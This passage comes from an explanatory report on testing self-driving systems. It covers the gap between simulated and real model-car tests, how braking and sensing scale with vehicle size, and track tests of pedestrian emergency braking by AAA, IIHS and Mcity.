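The researchers think the simulator hid the distribution shift because its scenery was too uniform. They copied each room's floor and lane markings into the simulator, but they don't mention copying the walls or furniture. If the missing central line had been enough to make the policy fail, the policy should have failed in simulation too, so the background or the lighting is a more likely cause. Too much changed between the rooms to tell which of the two it was.

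The modular system completed every run in the second room. The researchers credit its depth sensor, which doesn't depend on the colour of the floor or the look of the background. The modular system also had a large advantage over the end-to-end system because motion-capture cameras gave it the car's exact position, so it didn't have to find the lane by sight. A robot on a pavement would not have this help.

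Three physical runs of a learned policy were enough to expose a failure that simulation had missed. The cheap car helped make this possible, but the researchers also had to test it somewhere the policy had not trained.

### An earlier comparison

One of the Munich researchers had already compared a Donkey Car with a simulated copy. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 car on an 11-metre indoor track with no obstacles. They trained three network designs twice each, once on images from the real track and once on images from the simulator. All six networks then drove 50 laps in the environment their training images came from, without leaving the road.

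In these normal conditions, the simulated and real cars issued a similar range of steering commands, and statistical tests found no significant difference between them, but the cars' positions in the lane differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, and its networks' outputs were more uncertain. The researchers suggest image noise and delays in the car's mechanical parts as causes. A set of steering angles doesn't include their timing, so two cars can use the same angles and follow different paths. A tester who had checked only the steering commands would have wrongly concluded that the simulated driving transferred to the real car.

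Stocco and colleagues then used software to distort the camera images with blur, noise, artificial fog and other effects. They tested 285 combinations of network, distortion and strength, each for one lap in simulation and one on the real track. The simulated cars left the road on 197 laps and the physical car on 206. A developer who compared only these totals would miss how often the paired laps differed. The outcome was equally severe in both settings for 58% of the combinations, worse on the real track for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%.

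Adversarial images, in which an attacker adds a faint pattern calculated to mislead the network, disrupted driving more in simulation than in the real world. The simulated result was worse in 16 of 36 comparisons between the two, and the real result was never worse. One network failed under eight of its 12 simulated attacks and none of the real ones. The researchers think the natural variation in real images weakens the pattern.

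Each combination had only one lap in each world, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. If a distortion makes the real car fail half the time, two real laps will disagree half the time. The Munich team repeated its runs, which makes its differences easier to interpret. The studies also differed in training. In 2021 the simulated car used a network trained on simulated images, while in Munich a network trained on real images drove in both worlds. This may be why the earlier simulated cars drove well until their images were distorted, while the Munich policy failed in simulation as soon as the layout became difficult.

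### Which simulated results to check

Physical tests are slow, so a developer has to decide which simulated results to repeat on a real car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco propose replaying critical cases and failures first found in simulation in mixed reality. Replaying failures would help identify those that occur only in simulation, but it would do little to reveal failures that simulation missed. For example, the modular system never failed in simulation on the harder layout, so there would have been no failure to replay.

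*Mind the Gap!* describes a method better suited to that problem. The physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 tests that the simulated cars had passed. The researchers ranked these 86 tests by how uncertain the network had been during the simulated lap and selected those above the median. Repeating only these 42 tests on the physical car would have found 21 of the 25 failures. The researchers report the four missed failures as 5% of tests, which is correct as a share of all 86, but the method still missed 16% of the failures. It also needs a network that provides an uncertainty estimate, which a rule-based detector like the one in Munich does not provide.

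A more realistic simulator may narrow the gap. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco acknowledge that their simulator was not fully photorealistic and may have exaggerated the problem, though they expect similar trouble with industrial ones. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple simulator with a detailed one, using software that also runs on a full-size research car. In one scenario a pedestrian crosses the road, and the car fails if it is still moving within a metre of the person. The researchers took a sample of the tests that the car had passed in the simple simulator and repeated them in the detailed one, where it failed 20% of them. The simple simulator gave the software the exact positions of obstacles, much as the Munich team did when it bypassed the depth sensor, so tests there could not reveal detection faults.

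Sorokin and colleagues ran no physical tests, so their study does not show how closely the detailed simulator matches reality. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) found that two simulators together predicted the failures of a simulated copy of a model car better than either did alone. But simulators that share a mistake can agree with one another and still be wrong about the real road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues therefore ask researchers to run matched simulated and physical tests and publish how many passed in both, failed in both, passed only in simulation, and passed only in the physical test.

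### From fixed boxes to people

The Munich results come from three layouts in two rooms. They show that simulation can be wrong in both directions, but not how often this happens elsewhere. The tests also used a small model car indoors, so they don't show whether its braking and handling carry over to a full-size vehicle.

Fixed obstacles are a much easier test than pedestrians. The car can pass a box if it knows where the box is, and an error of a few centimetres seldom matters. With a walking person, the car also needs to know how fast she is moving, and small errors in position can become large errors in speed. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, as the Munich car's did, and a woman is standing still. If one reading puts her 3 centimetres too far away and the next puts her 3 centimetres too near, she seems to have moved 6 centimetres towards the car in 50 milliseconds.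 That is 1.2 metres per second, a normal walking pace. Averaging over more readings reduces the error but makes the car slower to notice when she steps out. Neither a simulator with unrealistically clean readings nor a physical test with boxes would reveal this problem.

Few researchers have studied this part of the reality gap. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 12 were about the realism of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, and one was about whether a small vehicle can stand in for a full-size one.

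Mixed reality could help because a virtual child can run out in front of a real car with real sensors without endangering anyone. But the child would move only as programmed, and the car's camera would see a drawing of a child. Adding a live person solves the first problem. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a rig that has someone ride a stationary bicycle while a real automated shuttle drives elsewhere. Each sees the other in a shared virtual world, and the shuttle responds to the cyclist's gestures. The researchers checked the rig by comparing the shuttle's path with its path on a proving ground, which tests how faithfully the vehicle moves but not whether the cyclist behaves as they would on a road. Like the volunteers at Lincoln, a rider who knows the shuttle cannot hit them may take more chances.

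The alternative is to move a dummy across a test track in front of a physical car, which keeps the sensors and vehicle real but is slow. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), about eight people spent half a day setting up a full-size car and a pedestrian dummy, then another half day doing around 25 runs. At that pace, the 3,000 failure-free encounters needed to bound a failure rate at one in 1,000 would take 60 full days, not counting setup.

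## Braking and reacting at different vehicle sizes

A model car could run those 3,000 encounters at much lower cost. *Donkey Car platform for autonomous driving research* (Petrović, 2023), a University of Tartu thesis, puts the price of a model car at €350 and that of a full-size research car at more than €100,000. But a model car may stop in time for a person when the full-size car it represents would not, because stopping distance is not proportional to either speed or vehicle length.

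### Reaction distance and braking distance

When somebody steps into the path, the vehicle first travels at its old speed while its sensors, computer and brakes respond. At speed v and with a delay of t seconds, it covers v·t. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so it covers a further v²/(2a). Together:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A vehicle that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about half a metre to stop from 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. It travels 0.30 metres before braking and 0.22 while braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), about nine times the speed, it travels 2.8 metres before braking and 19.3 while braking. The total is about 22 metres, 42 times the stopping distance at walking pace.

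Reaction also accounts for a smaller share of the stopping distance at higher speeds, falling from 57% at walking pace to 13% at 50 km/h. A slow test therefore mostly measures how quickly the system reacts, while on the road the outcome depends mainly on brakes and tyres. If worn tyres reduced braking from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the slow vehicle would travel 6 centimetres further before stopping, which a tester would hardly notice, and the fast one would travel almost 5 metres further.

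### How speed and time scale with length

A tester can choose a speed at which a model vehicle's braking distance shrinks in proportion to its size, which is better than just driving it slowly. Friction limits how hard a vehicle can brake. The tyres can exert a braking force of at most μmg, where μ is the friction coefficient, m the vehicle's mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by the mass gives a maximum deceleration of μg, so a toy and a lorry with the same friction coefficient can slow down equally fast.

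To brake like the full-size car, a 1:10 model must stop in one-tenth the distance. Since the deceleration is the same, v² must be ten times smaller, so v must be √10, or 3.16, times smaller. Time is distance divided by speed, so it shrinks by a factor of 10/3.16, which is also 3.16. When friction and gravity are unchanged, speed and time both scale with the square root of length. This condition is called dynamic similarity. A film of the model, slowed down 3.16 times, would show the same motion as a film of the car.

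| Quantity | Scales with | 1:10 model | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | unchanged | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Speed | √length | 4.4 m/s | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) |
| Delay | √length | 0.1 s | 0.32 s |
| Braking distance | length | 1.9 m | 19.3 m |
| Mass, same materials | length³ | 1.5 kg | 1,500 kg |
| Energy of motion | length⁴ | 14 J | 145,000 J |

In a 1:10 model, speed and time should be divided by the square root of ten, about 3.2. If we treat the Rochester car as a 1:10 model, its 1.5 metres per second corresponds to only 17 km/h, and its tenth of a second between images to 0.32 seconds. Dividing speed by ten, like length, would make 1.4 metres per second stand for 50 km/h. The model would then brake to a stop in 19 centimetres, which scales up to 1.9 metres, a tenth of what a full-size car needs at that speed.

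Computers do not run faster on smaller cars, so processing delay matters more on a scale model. In the final version of the Tartu thesis, *Small-scale cars for autonomous driving research* (2023), Petrović ran three object detectors on a 1:16 car. The fastest processed 7.2 images a second and the slowest 0.43, compared with 10 to 63 a second for related detectors on real vehicles. Times scale by a factor of four at 1:16, so the fastest detector's 0.14 seconds per image is equivalent to 0.55 seconds on a full-size car. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 8 metres in that time. Reacting in time is therefore harder for a model driven at its properly scaled speed than for a full-size car with the same computer. The model may fail because its computer is too slow, even if its driving policy is sound.

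### Three cars sharing one set of braking data

The square-root rule covers only speed, length, friction and gravity. Real vehicles also differ in wheelbase and weight distribution, and they steer while braking. At the University of Sherbrooke in Quebec, Therrien, Lecompte and Girard tested whether cars of different sizes could still learn from one another's braking data (*Using the Buckingham π Theorem for Multi-System Transfer Learning*, 2023).

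A relationship between physical quantities cannot depend on whether someone measures in metres or feet, so the units must cancel. Under the Buckingham π theorem, a relationship between N quantities built from P independent dimensions, such as length and time, can usually be rewritten as one between N − P pure numbers.

In the simplest version of the Sherbrooke problem, a car enters an emergency stop at speed v, brakes at rate a, holds a steering angle δ and has a distance l between its axles. The task is to predict how far forward it ends up, X. That makes five quantities and two dimensions, length and time, which leaves three pure numbers:

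X/l, al/v² and δ

The first, X/l, is the stopping distance in wheelbases, and the other two determine it. For a car braking in a straight line, X = v²/(2a), so X/l = 1/(2(al/v²)). A car with a wheelbase of 0.345 metres that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 2 metres per second stops in 0.40 metres. One with a wheelbase of 0.475 metres, braking equally hard from 2.35 metres per second, stops in 0.55 metres. Both have an al/v² of 0.43 and stop in 1.16 wheelbases, so the stopping distance in wheelbases measured on one car also applies to the other.

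The team used three modified Traxxas cars: a small 1:10 car with a wheelbase of 0.345 metres, a second 1:10 car with a stretched chassis and a wheelbase of 0.853 metres, and a large 1:5 car with a wheelbase of 0.475 metres. They used XGBoost, a standard learning program that combines many small decision trees, to predict each car's final position and heading from either the raw measurements or the pure numbers.

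The researchers first generated data with a simple simulator in which the tyres never slip, using 5,500 combinations of speed, braking and steering for each car. They then drove the real cars indoors at 1 to 3.5 metres per second on three surfaces, with friction coefficients of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. For a 1:10 model, the top speed corresponds to 40 km/h in a full-size car. Each car made 540 stops, one for every combination of surface, speed, braking level and steering angle. These tests added friction, gravity and the loads on the front and rear wheels to the list of quantities, bringing it to nine. Because the quantities now involved three dimensions, including mass, they could be reduced to six pure numbers. One of these, gl/v², expresses the square-root rule, because it is the same for two cars when the ratio of their speeds equals the square root of the ratio of their lengths.

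Using the pure numbers made predictions from the three cars' shared data 4.8 times more accurate in simulation, but only 1.11 times more accurate in the real tests. Therrien and colleagues report these gains as 480% and 11%, which exaggerates the contrast because the first figure is the whole multiple and the second is only the increase. Adding hand-made pure numbers, such as the ratio of available grip to the grip the manoeuvre requires, raised the gains to 9.17 times in simulation and 1.28 times in the real tests (917% and 28%).

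Those figures average the errors in forward position, sideways position and heading. For a pedestrian in front of the car, the forward error matters most:

| Average error in forward stopping position | Raw measurements | Pure numbers | With hand-made additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, data from all three cars | 4.7 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Simulated, data from one other car | 26.5 cm | 2.0 cm | 1.6 cm |
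| Real, data from all three cars | 5.4 cm | 5.1 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Real, data from one other car | 30.3 cm | 37.5 cm | 37.8 cm |

The last row best matches the situation of a developer who has tested a scale model and wants to know how a full-size car will behave. In the rows with data from all three cars, the program had already trained on other stops by the car it was predicting. When it had to predict a real car's stops using data from a different car, rescaling increased the forward error. In the middle of the tested range, a car that didn't slip would stop in about half a metre, so an error of 37.5 centimetres is serious.

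Therrien and colleagues nonetheless write that the pure numbers improved predictions in every scenario they tested, and report an average gain of 1.05 times for this one. The sideways errors printed for this scenario match those in the simulation table to four decimal places, so somebody probably copied them by mistake. An average gain of 1.05 would fit a nearly unchanged sideways error, better predictions of heading and worse predictions of stopping position.

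### Why tyres spoil the scaling

The simulated car slowed exactly as commanded, but the real cars often could not because only their rear wheels braked. The small car's rear tyres carry 43% of its weight, so on the slipperiest surface they can slow it at no more than 0.09 g (9% of the acceleration due to gravity), while the commands ranged from 0.1 to 1 g. The same calculation for all three cars and surfaces suggests that 70 of the 90 combinations of car, surface and braking level required more braking than the tyres could provide. The calculation leaves out the forward shift of weight under braking, which would lower the limit further.

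Once a tyre slides, the braking command matters less than the contact between rubber and floor. The researchers described that contact with one constant friction coefficient per surface. A real tyre's grip varies with its load, its rubber and how fast it slides, but the inputs included none of these variations. Two cars could therefore have the same dimensionless numbers and still stop after different numbers of wheelbases, because the π theorem guarantees a match only if the list of relevant quantities is complete.

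Therrien and colleagues attribute the smaller gain mainly to tyres. That is plausible, but they did not isolate the cause. The position measurements were noisy, and suspension stiffness was also missing from the list. They suggest intermediate experiments that add one difficulty at a time.

In simulation, the improvement came from the physics in the ratios. Dividing each input by its largest value, which also removes the units, made almost no difference. Principal component analysis, a general statistical method for reducing the number of inputs, made the predictions worse.

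The study included no full-size vehicle. The large car was labelled 1:5, but its wheelbase was only 38% longer than the small car's. A family car's wheelbase is typically around 2.7 metres, nearly six times that of the large model. The three cars also distributed their weight differently. The small one had more on its front wheels, the stretched one had more than twice as much on its rear wheels as on its front, and the large one was balanced. They were therefore not accurate scale copies of one another. A carefully built copy might transfer better, but its developer would still have to find small tyres that grip and slide like large ones.

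### Moving a policy from one vehicle to another

The same theorem applies to controllers. *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) proves that a policy that is optimal for one system can be transferred exactly to another if the two are dimensionally similar, meaning that all the dimensionless numbers describing the vehicle and its task are equal. This holds whether the policy is a formula or a black-box neural network.

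The program converts the new vehicle's situation into the old vehicle's terms, runs the old policy, and converts its output back. Suppose a full-size car is travelling at 13.9 metres per second, 25 metres from an obstacle. The program gives a policy from a 1:10 model a speed of 4.4 metres per second and a distance of 2.5 metres. If the policy outputs braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car brakes at that rate, because deceleration, like steering angle, does not change with size. A policy that acted every tenth of a second on the model acts every 0.32 seconds on the car.

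Girard demonstrates the method with computed controllers for a pendulum and for a vehicle on a slippery surface, not with physical vehicles. The proof also assumes that the policy takes physical quantities such as positions and speeds as inputs. A policy that uses camera images would meet this assumption only if the whole scene shrank with the vehicle, so that every object appeared at the same angle in the image.

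The condition can sometimes be relaxed. Girard describes regimes, ranges of conditions in which some quantity stops affecting the result. Gentle braking on a dry floor is probably one, because a car that uses a fifth of its available grip stops in the same distance whether the friction coefficient is 0.8 or 0.9. Tests with a scale model could then show a good deal about how a policy slows for a pedestrian it has detected early. The Sherbrooke tests suggest that an emergency stop at the limit of grip is outside that regime.

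### A full-size person beside a model car

Friction and gravity are the same at both sizes, but a pedestrian in a model-car test is not scaled down with the car, which breaks the similarity. Beside a 1:10 car, a person 1.7 metres tall who walks at 1.4 metres per second corresponds to someone 17 metres tall moving at 4.4 metres per second, about three times walking pace. To represent an ordinary pedestrian, the tester would need a figure 17 centimetres tall moving at 0.44 metres per second.

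The mismatch can make the test too hard or too easy, depending on the layout. Suppose a pedestrian on a real street steps out from behind a van, one metre from the car's path. At 1.4 metres per second, she reaches the path in 0.71 seconds. If the tester shrinks the layout and has a real person start 10 centimetres from the model car's path, she reaches it in 0.07 seconds. Multiplying by 3.16 converts this to 0.23 seconds of full-size time, about a third of the warning the full-size car would have. If the person starts a full metre away, the policy has the equivalent of 2.3 seconds, about three times the full-size car's warning.

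A small figure on a rail would be the right size for a 1:10 car, but it would move only as programmed and could not hesitate or step back in response to the car. A real volunteer could react, but she would be too large relative to the car and would not fear it as she would a full-size vehicle.

The scaling problem arises when someone uses a small vehicle's record as evidence about a car, but not when they use it only to assess the small vehicle itself, such as a delivery robot.

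### Camera height and sensor range

A camera 14 centimetres above the ground on a 1:10 model car corresponds to one at 1.4 metres on a full-size car, but their views would match only if everything around them, including people, were scaled too. If both cameras point straight ahead with a 45-degree vertical field of view, a 1.7-metre person's head leaves the low camera's frame within 3.8 metres and the high camera's within 0.7 metres. At the distances where a slow model car has to react, its policy therefore learns mostly from legs and torsos. Moving that policy to a full-size car would create a distribution shift even if the street and the people were the same.

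Distance estimates from the low camera are also less accurate. Many vision systems estimate a person's distance by locating the point in the image where the feet meet the ground. If each image has 480 rows of pixels, that point shifts by about 27 rows in the high camera's image when a person moves from 5 to 6 metres away, but by only three rows in the low camera's. An error of two rows therefore barely changes the high camera's estimate but could put the low camera's off by more than half a metre. Poor distance estimates on a scale model may result from its low viewpoint and would then disappear on a car.

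Sensor range has the opposite effect, making the small vehicle look safer than a full-size car with the same sensor would be. The depth sensor on the Munich model car could detect objects up to five metres away, nearly ten times the half-metre in which a vehicle at walking pace can stop. With the delay and braking assumed above, a full-size car could stop within five metres only at speeds up to about 22 km/h. At 50 km/h, it would still be moving fast when it reached the person. A road car needs a longer-range sensor, which would have different errors and blind spots, so the model car's detection record would no longer apply.

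Petrović found that a mismatch between a small car and full-size surroundings can stop a system from working at all. The 1:16 car made acceptable maps of university corridors with its lidar but could not produce a usable map of Müürivahe, a street in Tallinn. Petrović blames the people and vehicles that kept moving through the scans, as well as the size of the street relative to the car.

### The force of a collision

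If a model car were an exact copy in the same materials, its mass would scale with the cube of its length, and the square of its speed would scale with its length. At 1:10, its kinetic energy, ½mv², would be 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 times smaller than the full-size car's. Research models are heavier than exact copies because they carry computers and batteries. The small Sherbrooke car weighs 6.8 kilograms, so at 4.4 metres per second it has about 66 joules of kinetic energy, which is 2,200 times less than a 1,500-kilogram car has at 50 km/h.

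Even this ratio predicts injury poorly, because most of a car's energy stays with the car. If a vehicle strikes a 75-kilogram pedestrian and the two then move at the same speed, the full-size car brings the person to 13.2 metres per second almost at once, and crushing and bending absorb about 6,900 joules. The model car changes the person's speed by 0.37 metres per second, and the collision absorbs 60 joules, 115 times less. In practice the model car would hit an ankle, and the most likely injury would come from a fall.

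The ratio is 10,000, 2,200 or 115, depending on what is compared, and none of these numbers can be used to work out from a bruised ankle how badly a car would injure someone. In the formula for deployment risk, tests with a model car can at best inform the estimate of how often collisions happen. The estimate of severity has to come from other data, such as crash records.

### What researchers have compared with full-size cars

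Few researchers have checked these arguments against a full-size vehicle. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only one, *On the Suitability of Small-Sized Vehicles for Autonomous-Driving Research* by Petrović and Muhammad (2025), asked whether a small vehicle can stand in for a full-size one. The review may have missed others, because its search required terms about simulation and reality, which a paper comparing two physical vehicles might not use. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that running software on a physical model does not show that the results transfer to a full-size car.

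Petrović's thesis, which Muhammad supervised, addressed the same question and shows how difficult the comparison is. A neural network drove the 1:16 car around an indoor toy city, and Petrović compared the results with those of networks that had driven a Lexus RX450h on a 10-kilometre rally course in Estonia. Two versions of the model car's network needed 18 and 20 interventions, while two versions of the Lexus's needed 18 and 12. On a measure of how abruptly the steering commands changed, the model car scored 38.6 and 36.8 degrees per second and the Lexus 33.1 and 31.9. Petrović concludes that small cars closely match real ones in this kind of driving.

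The two vehicles' intervention totals are similar, but this could easily be a coincidence and does not support that conclusion. The thesis gives no distance for the model car's runs, so readers cannot calculate its interventions per kilometre, with or without scaling the distance. The vehicles used different networks on different courses, neither of which involved pedestrians, and Petrović did not match their speeds by the square-root rule. The model car also slowed down as its battery drained, and most of its interventions came at two tight corners. As future work, the thesis proposes an environment for testing both sizes of vehicle.

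*From Small-Scale to Full-Scale*, by Schäfer and Alrifaee, which circulated as a preprint in February 2024, also assesses whether results from small-scale testbeds for connected and automated vehicles could transfer to full-size vehicles. According to *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Mokhtarian, Xu and colleagues, 2024), it divides the transition into four aspects, namely the vehicle, communication, automation and the environment. This division is useful because a test can carry over in one respect and fail in another. For example, route-planning software may work unchanged on a larger car while the braking distances from the small-scale test are wrong for that car.

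Mokhtarian and colleagues, several of whom build such testbeds, describe the obstacles. Indoor cars often get their position from overhead cameras, which streets do not have. The lighting is steady and the road markings are clean. The models do not reproduce changing loads, tyre wear or suspension settings, and all the testbeds examined lack the variety of real traffic, including its pedestrians. *Reduced Scale Mobile Robots for Autonomous Driving Research* (2025), another review, still lists transfer to real vehicles as a subject for future work and recommends longer and more random experiments.

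### What scaled testbeds do well

Scaled testbeds are useful mostly for finding faults that have little to do with vehicle size. Petrović's object detector, for example, first ran in the same program loop as the driving commands, so the car had to wait for each image and drove erratically. Running the detector separately fixed the problem. The same mistake could affect a full-size car, but it was much safer to find it on a small one. A simulator that pauses until the software has finished each calculation might never have revealed it.

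Testbeds also make it affordable to run many vehicles together. Four of the nine testbeds that Mokhtarian and colleagues examined in detail can run up to 20 vehicles, enough to reproduce something like the Chicago pile-up. Because the conditions are controlled, researchers can also repeat an encounter hundreds of times while changing one thing.

*Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of 54 small-scale and 13 full-scale testbeds, concludes that motion planning and control benefit most from small platforms, and that perception can be tested at either size. This is reasonable for choosing a gap, following a path or slowing gently. It is less convincing for emergency braking, the part of control that transferred worst between the Sherbrooke cars, and for perception when the people are full-size and the camera is at ankle height. The survey also found that researchers choose a size largely for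 simplicity and convenience.

Even a well-equipped testbed can represent only a limited range of speeds. *Testing Autonomous Driving Control Algorithms with Scaled Vehicles* (2026) describes 1:18 cars in an arena six metres by five, equivalent to 108 metres by 90. At that scale, 50 km/h becomes 3.3 metres per second. A car at that speed would travel the length of the arena in less than two seconds and would need about a metre to brake.

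Researchers could test directly whether small-scale braking results transfer to a road car by building a 1:10 copy with the same weight distribution. They would brake both vehicles on the same surface, with the car travelling 3.16 times as fast as the model. If the model's braking distances, multiplied by ten, matched the car's for gentle stops but not for hard ones, the deceleration at which they diverged would mark the limit of the model's usefulness for predicting the car's braking. Researchers could extend the comparison to crossing encounters by using a moving pedestrian dummy of standard height for the car and one a tenth as tall for the model.

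## Full-size cars and pedestrian dummies on test tracks

Testing a full-size car with a life-size dummy avoids the scaling problem. The car has the same brakes, tyres, headlights and camera height as on the road, so its stopping distance needs no conversion. Samples are usually still small because every run needs a closed track, a robotic platform and a crew. The dummy follows a programmed path. This avoids the problem at Lincoln, where volunteers who knew they were safe may have walked more boldly than usual, but a dummy can't hesitate, break into a run or step back.

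### Four cars and 80 runs

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, reports tests of pedestrian emergency braking on four production cars. In this driver-assistance function, a person drives and the system brakes only when it detects somebody in the car's path and a collision seems close. Neural networks may do some of the detection, but no learned policy drove the cars.

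In each run, the driver held a steady 40 km/h (25 mph) on a straight, dry track. A low robotic platform carried a dummy the size of an average man across the car's path at a right angle and at 5 km/h, starting four metres from the middle of the path. AAA timed the crossing so that a car that didn't slow down would hit the dummy with the middle of its bumper. When the car gave its collision warning, the driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second but did not brake. At night, the only light came from the car's low-beam headlights.

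Each car made five runs in each of four conditions, for 80 runs in total. The high-visibility outfit was a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those road workers wear. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
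| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| All four | 18/20 | 19/20 | 12/20 | 13/20 |

In 2019, AAA ran the same night test on earlier versions of these four models. Those cars hit the dummy in all 16 runs and never braked. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs (60%). Chance alone would produce a difference this large far less than one time in a thousand, so these models have clearly improved.

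The 60% average is a poor guide to any particular car, because the four cars ranged from 20% to 100%. The average would have been 90% if AAA had tested only the Camry and the Tesla, and 30% if it had tested only the Accord and the Malibu. Five runs per car are also too few to estimate each car's rate precisely. The Camry's five night runs without a collision in ordinary clothing are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

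AAA counted any run without contact as a success, however close the car came. By day, the Tesla never applied its emergency brakes for the dummy in ordinary clothing. It slowed only because its electric motor brakes the car gently when the driver lifts off the accelerator. The car hit the dummy twice, at about 26 km/h, and missed it three times by 14 to 22 centimetres. Motor braking could not have stopped the car in the distance available, so in those three runs the dummy had almost certainly walked out of the car's path.

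The Tesla's night results also depended on the test driver. The driver had lifted off the accelerator, slowing the car to about 31 km/h, before its emergency brakes came on about 0.4 seconds before impact. At 40 km/h, the car would have had roughly 4 metres left and needed 6 to stop. A driver who ignored the warning might therefore have hit the dummy in runs that AAA recorded as successes.

Counting only collisions also hides differences in severity. The Malibu hit the dummy in ordinary clothing four times at night, at 11, 21, 35 and 39 km/h. A car at 11 km/h has about 8% of the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h, so braking had made the slowest collision much less dangerous, even though it counts as a failure.

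### Reflective clothing at night

The night-time totals for the two outfits are almost identical, at 12 and 13 successes in 20, but the effect of clothing differed between cars. The Malibu and the Tesla did better when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, and the Camry avoided it every time in either outfit. In all five of its runs with the high-visibility clothing, the Accord hit the dummy at full speed without giving a warning or braking.

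The Accord's five failures in five runs show a serious fault, since they would be unlikely if its failure rate in this situation were below 55%. They are weaker evidence that the clothing caused the fault. The Accord had also failed to react in two of its five night runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The Malibu's improvement from one success to three is even weaker evidence that the clothing had an effect, because chance would produce a change of that size about half the time.

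IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) makes the clothing explanation more likely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, tested three 2023 cars at the same speed, also in the dark with a dummy crossing at a right angle. When the dummy wore black clothing with reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all, even with extra lighting over the crossing. When it wore plain black clothing under the brightest of these lights, the Honda slowed by 39% and the Mazda by 84%. A Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one run, so reflective clothing does not inevitably cause the problem.

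Neither study establishes why the systems failed. David Kidd, who led the IIHS study, says the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". Reflective material sends light back towards its source, so at night a camera near the headlights may see bright bands around a dark body. For a detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes, this would be a distribution shift. That would fit the Accord's results, because the car stopped for the same outfit in all five daytime runs. The placement of the reflective material also seems to matter. The Mazda slowed by more than half when the dummy wore a reflective jacket, but did not slow at all when the dummy wore strips on its limbs.

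A walking-speed test with a model car would be unlikely to find this fault, which appears only when darkness, headlights and reflective clothing are combined. A model car could drive among students on a campus for weeks without encountering all three. Even if a tester staged them, the model would need headlights near its camera, as on a real car. The model can also stop in about half a metre, so it could avoid a person it detected only at that distance, whereas the Accord avoided the dummy at night only when it began braking 9 or 10 metres away. The result would apply to the model car's camera and detector, not the Accord's.

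### Crossings of graded difficulty at Mcity

AAA repeated a single crossing and did not test harder ones. A broader assessment at Mcity, a test track at the University of Michigan, varies the difficulty. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a test that an independent body could run without access to a car's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave fuller results in October 2026.

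One part resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, including responding to people who cross at a crosswalk and people who cross elsewhere.

1. The testers describe each crossing by the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance when the pedestrian steps out.
2. They calculate the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision.
3. They compare this with how hard human drivers brake in recorded traffic. For pedestrian crossings, a case is low-risk if it needs braking of 0.33 to 1.96 metres per second squared, medium-risk up to 3.78 and high-risk up to 7.06. They leave out easier cases as trivial and harder ones as impossible.
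4. They run each case three times. A single collision fails the case, one failed case fails the skill, and one failed skill fails the whole test.

This scale also shows that AAA's crossing was easy. The dummy began to move when the car was 40 metres away, about 3.6 seconds before the dummy would reach the middle of the car's path. A car that reacted at once could have stopped by braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, which Mcity would class as low-risk. AAA's test therefore mainly shows whether a car detects a visible person and brakes, while Mcity's hardest cases also test whether it can react with almost no time left.

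Liu and colleagues first applied the test in simulation to Autoware.Universe, a free modular driving system. The software passed six of the 14 skills. It had no collisions in 150 runs when the pedestrian used a crosswalk, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs when they crossed elsewhere. The car drove at 18 km/h in both tests, and the risk levels were the same. The simulator gave the software everyone's exact position, so poor detection cannot explain these collisions. A developer who tested only at crosswalks could have concluded with 95% confidence that the failure rate there was below 2%, but would not have measured the risk when pedestrians crossed elsewhere.

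The second part of the assessment estimates how often a system would crash in ordinary traffic. Because crashes are rare, the simulator makes other road users behave dangerously more often than they really do, then corrects for this:

crash rate = Σ (weight of each crash) ÷ miles driven

Each simulated crash is weighted by the probability of the events leading to it in normal traffic divided by their probability in the simulator. If drivers run red lights 1,000 times too often in the simulator, a crash caused by running a red light counts as a thousandth of a crash. Over about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware's estimated rate was about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. This method gets much more information from each lap, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the simulator models people's behavior.

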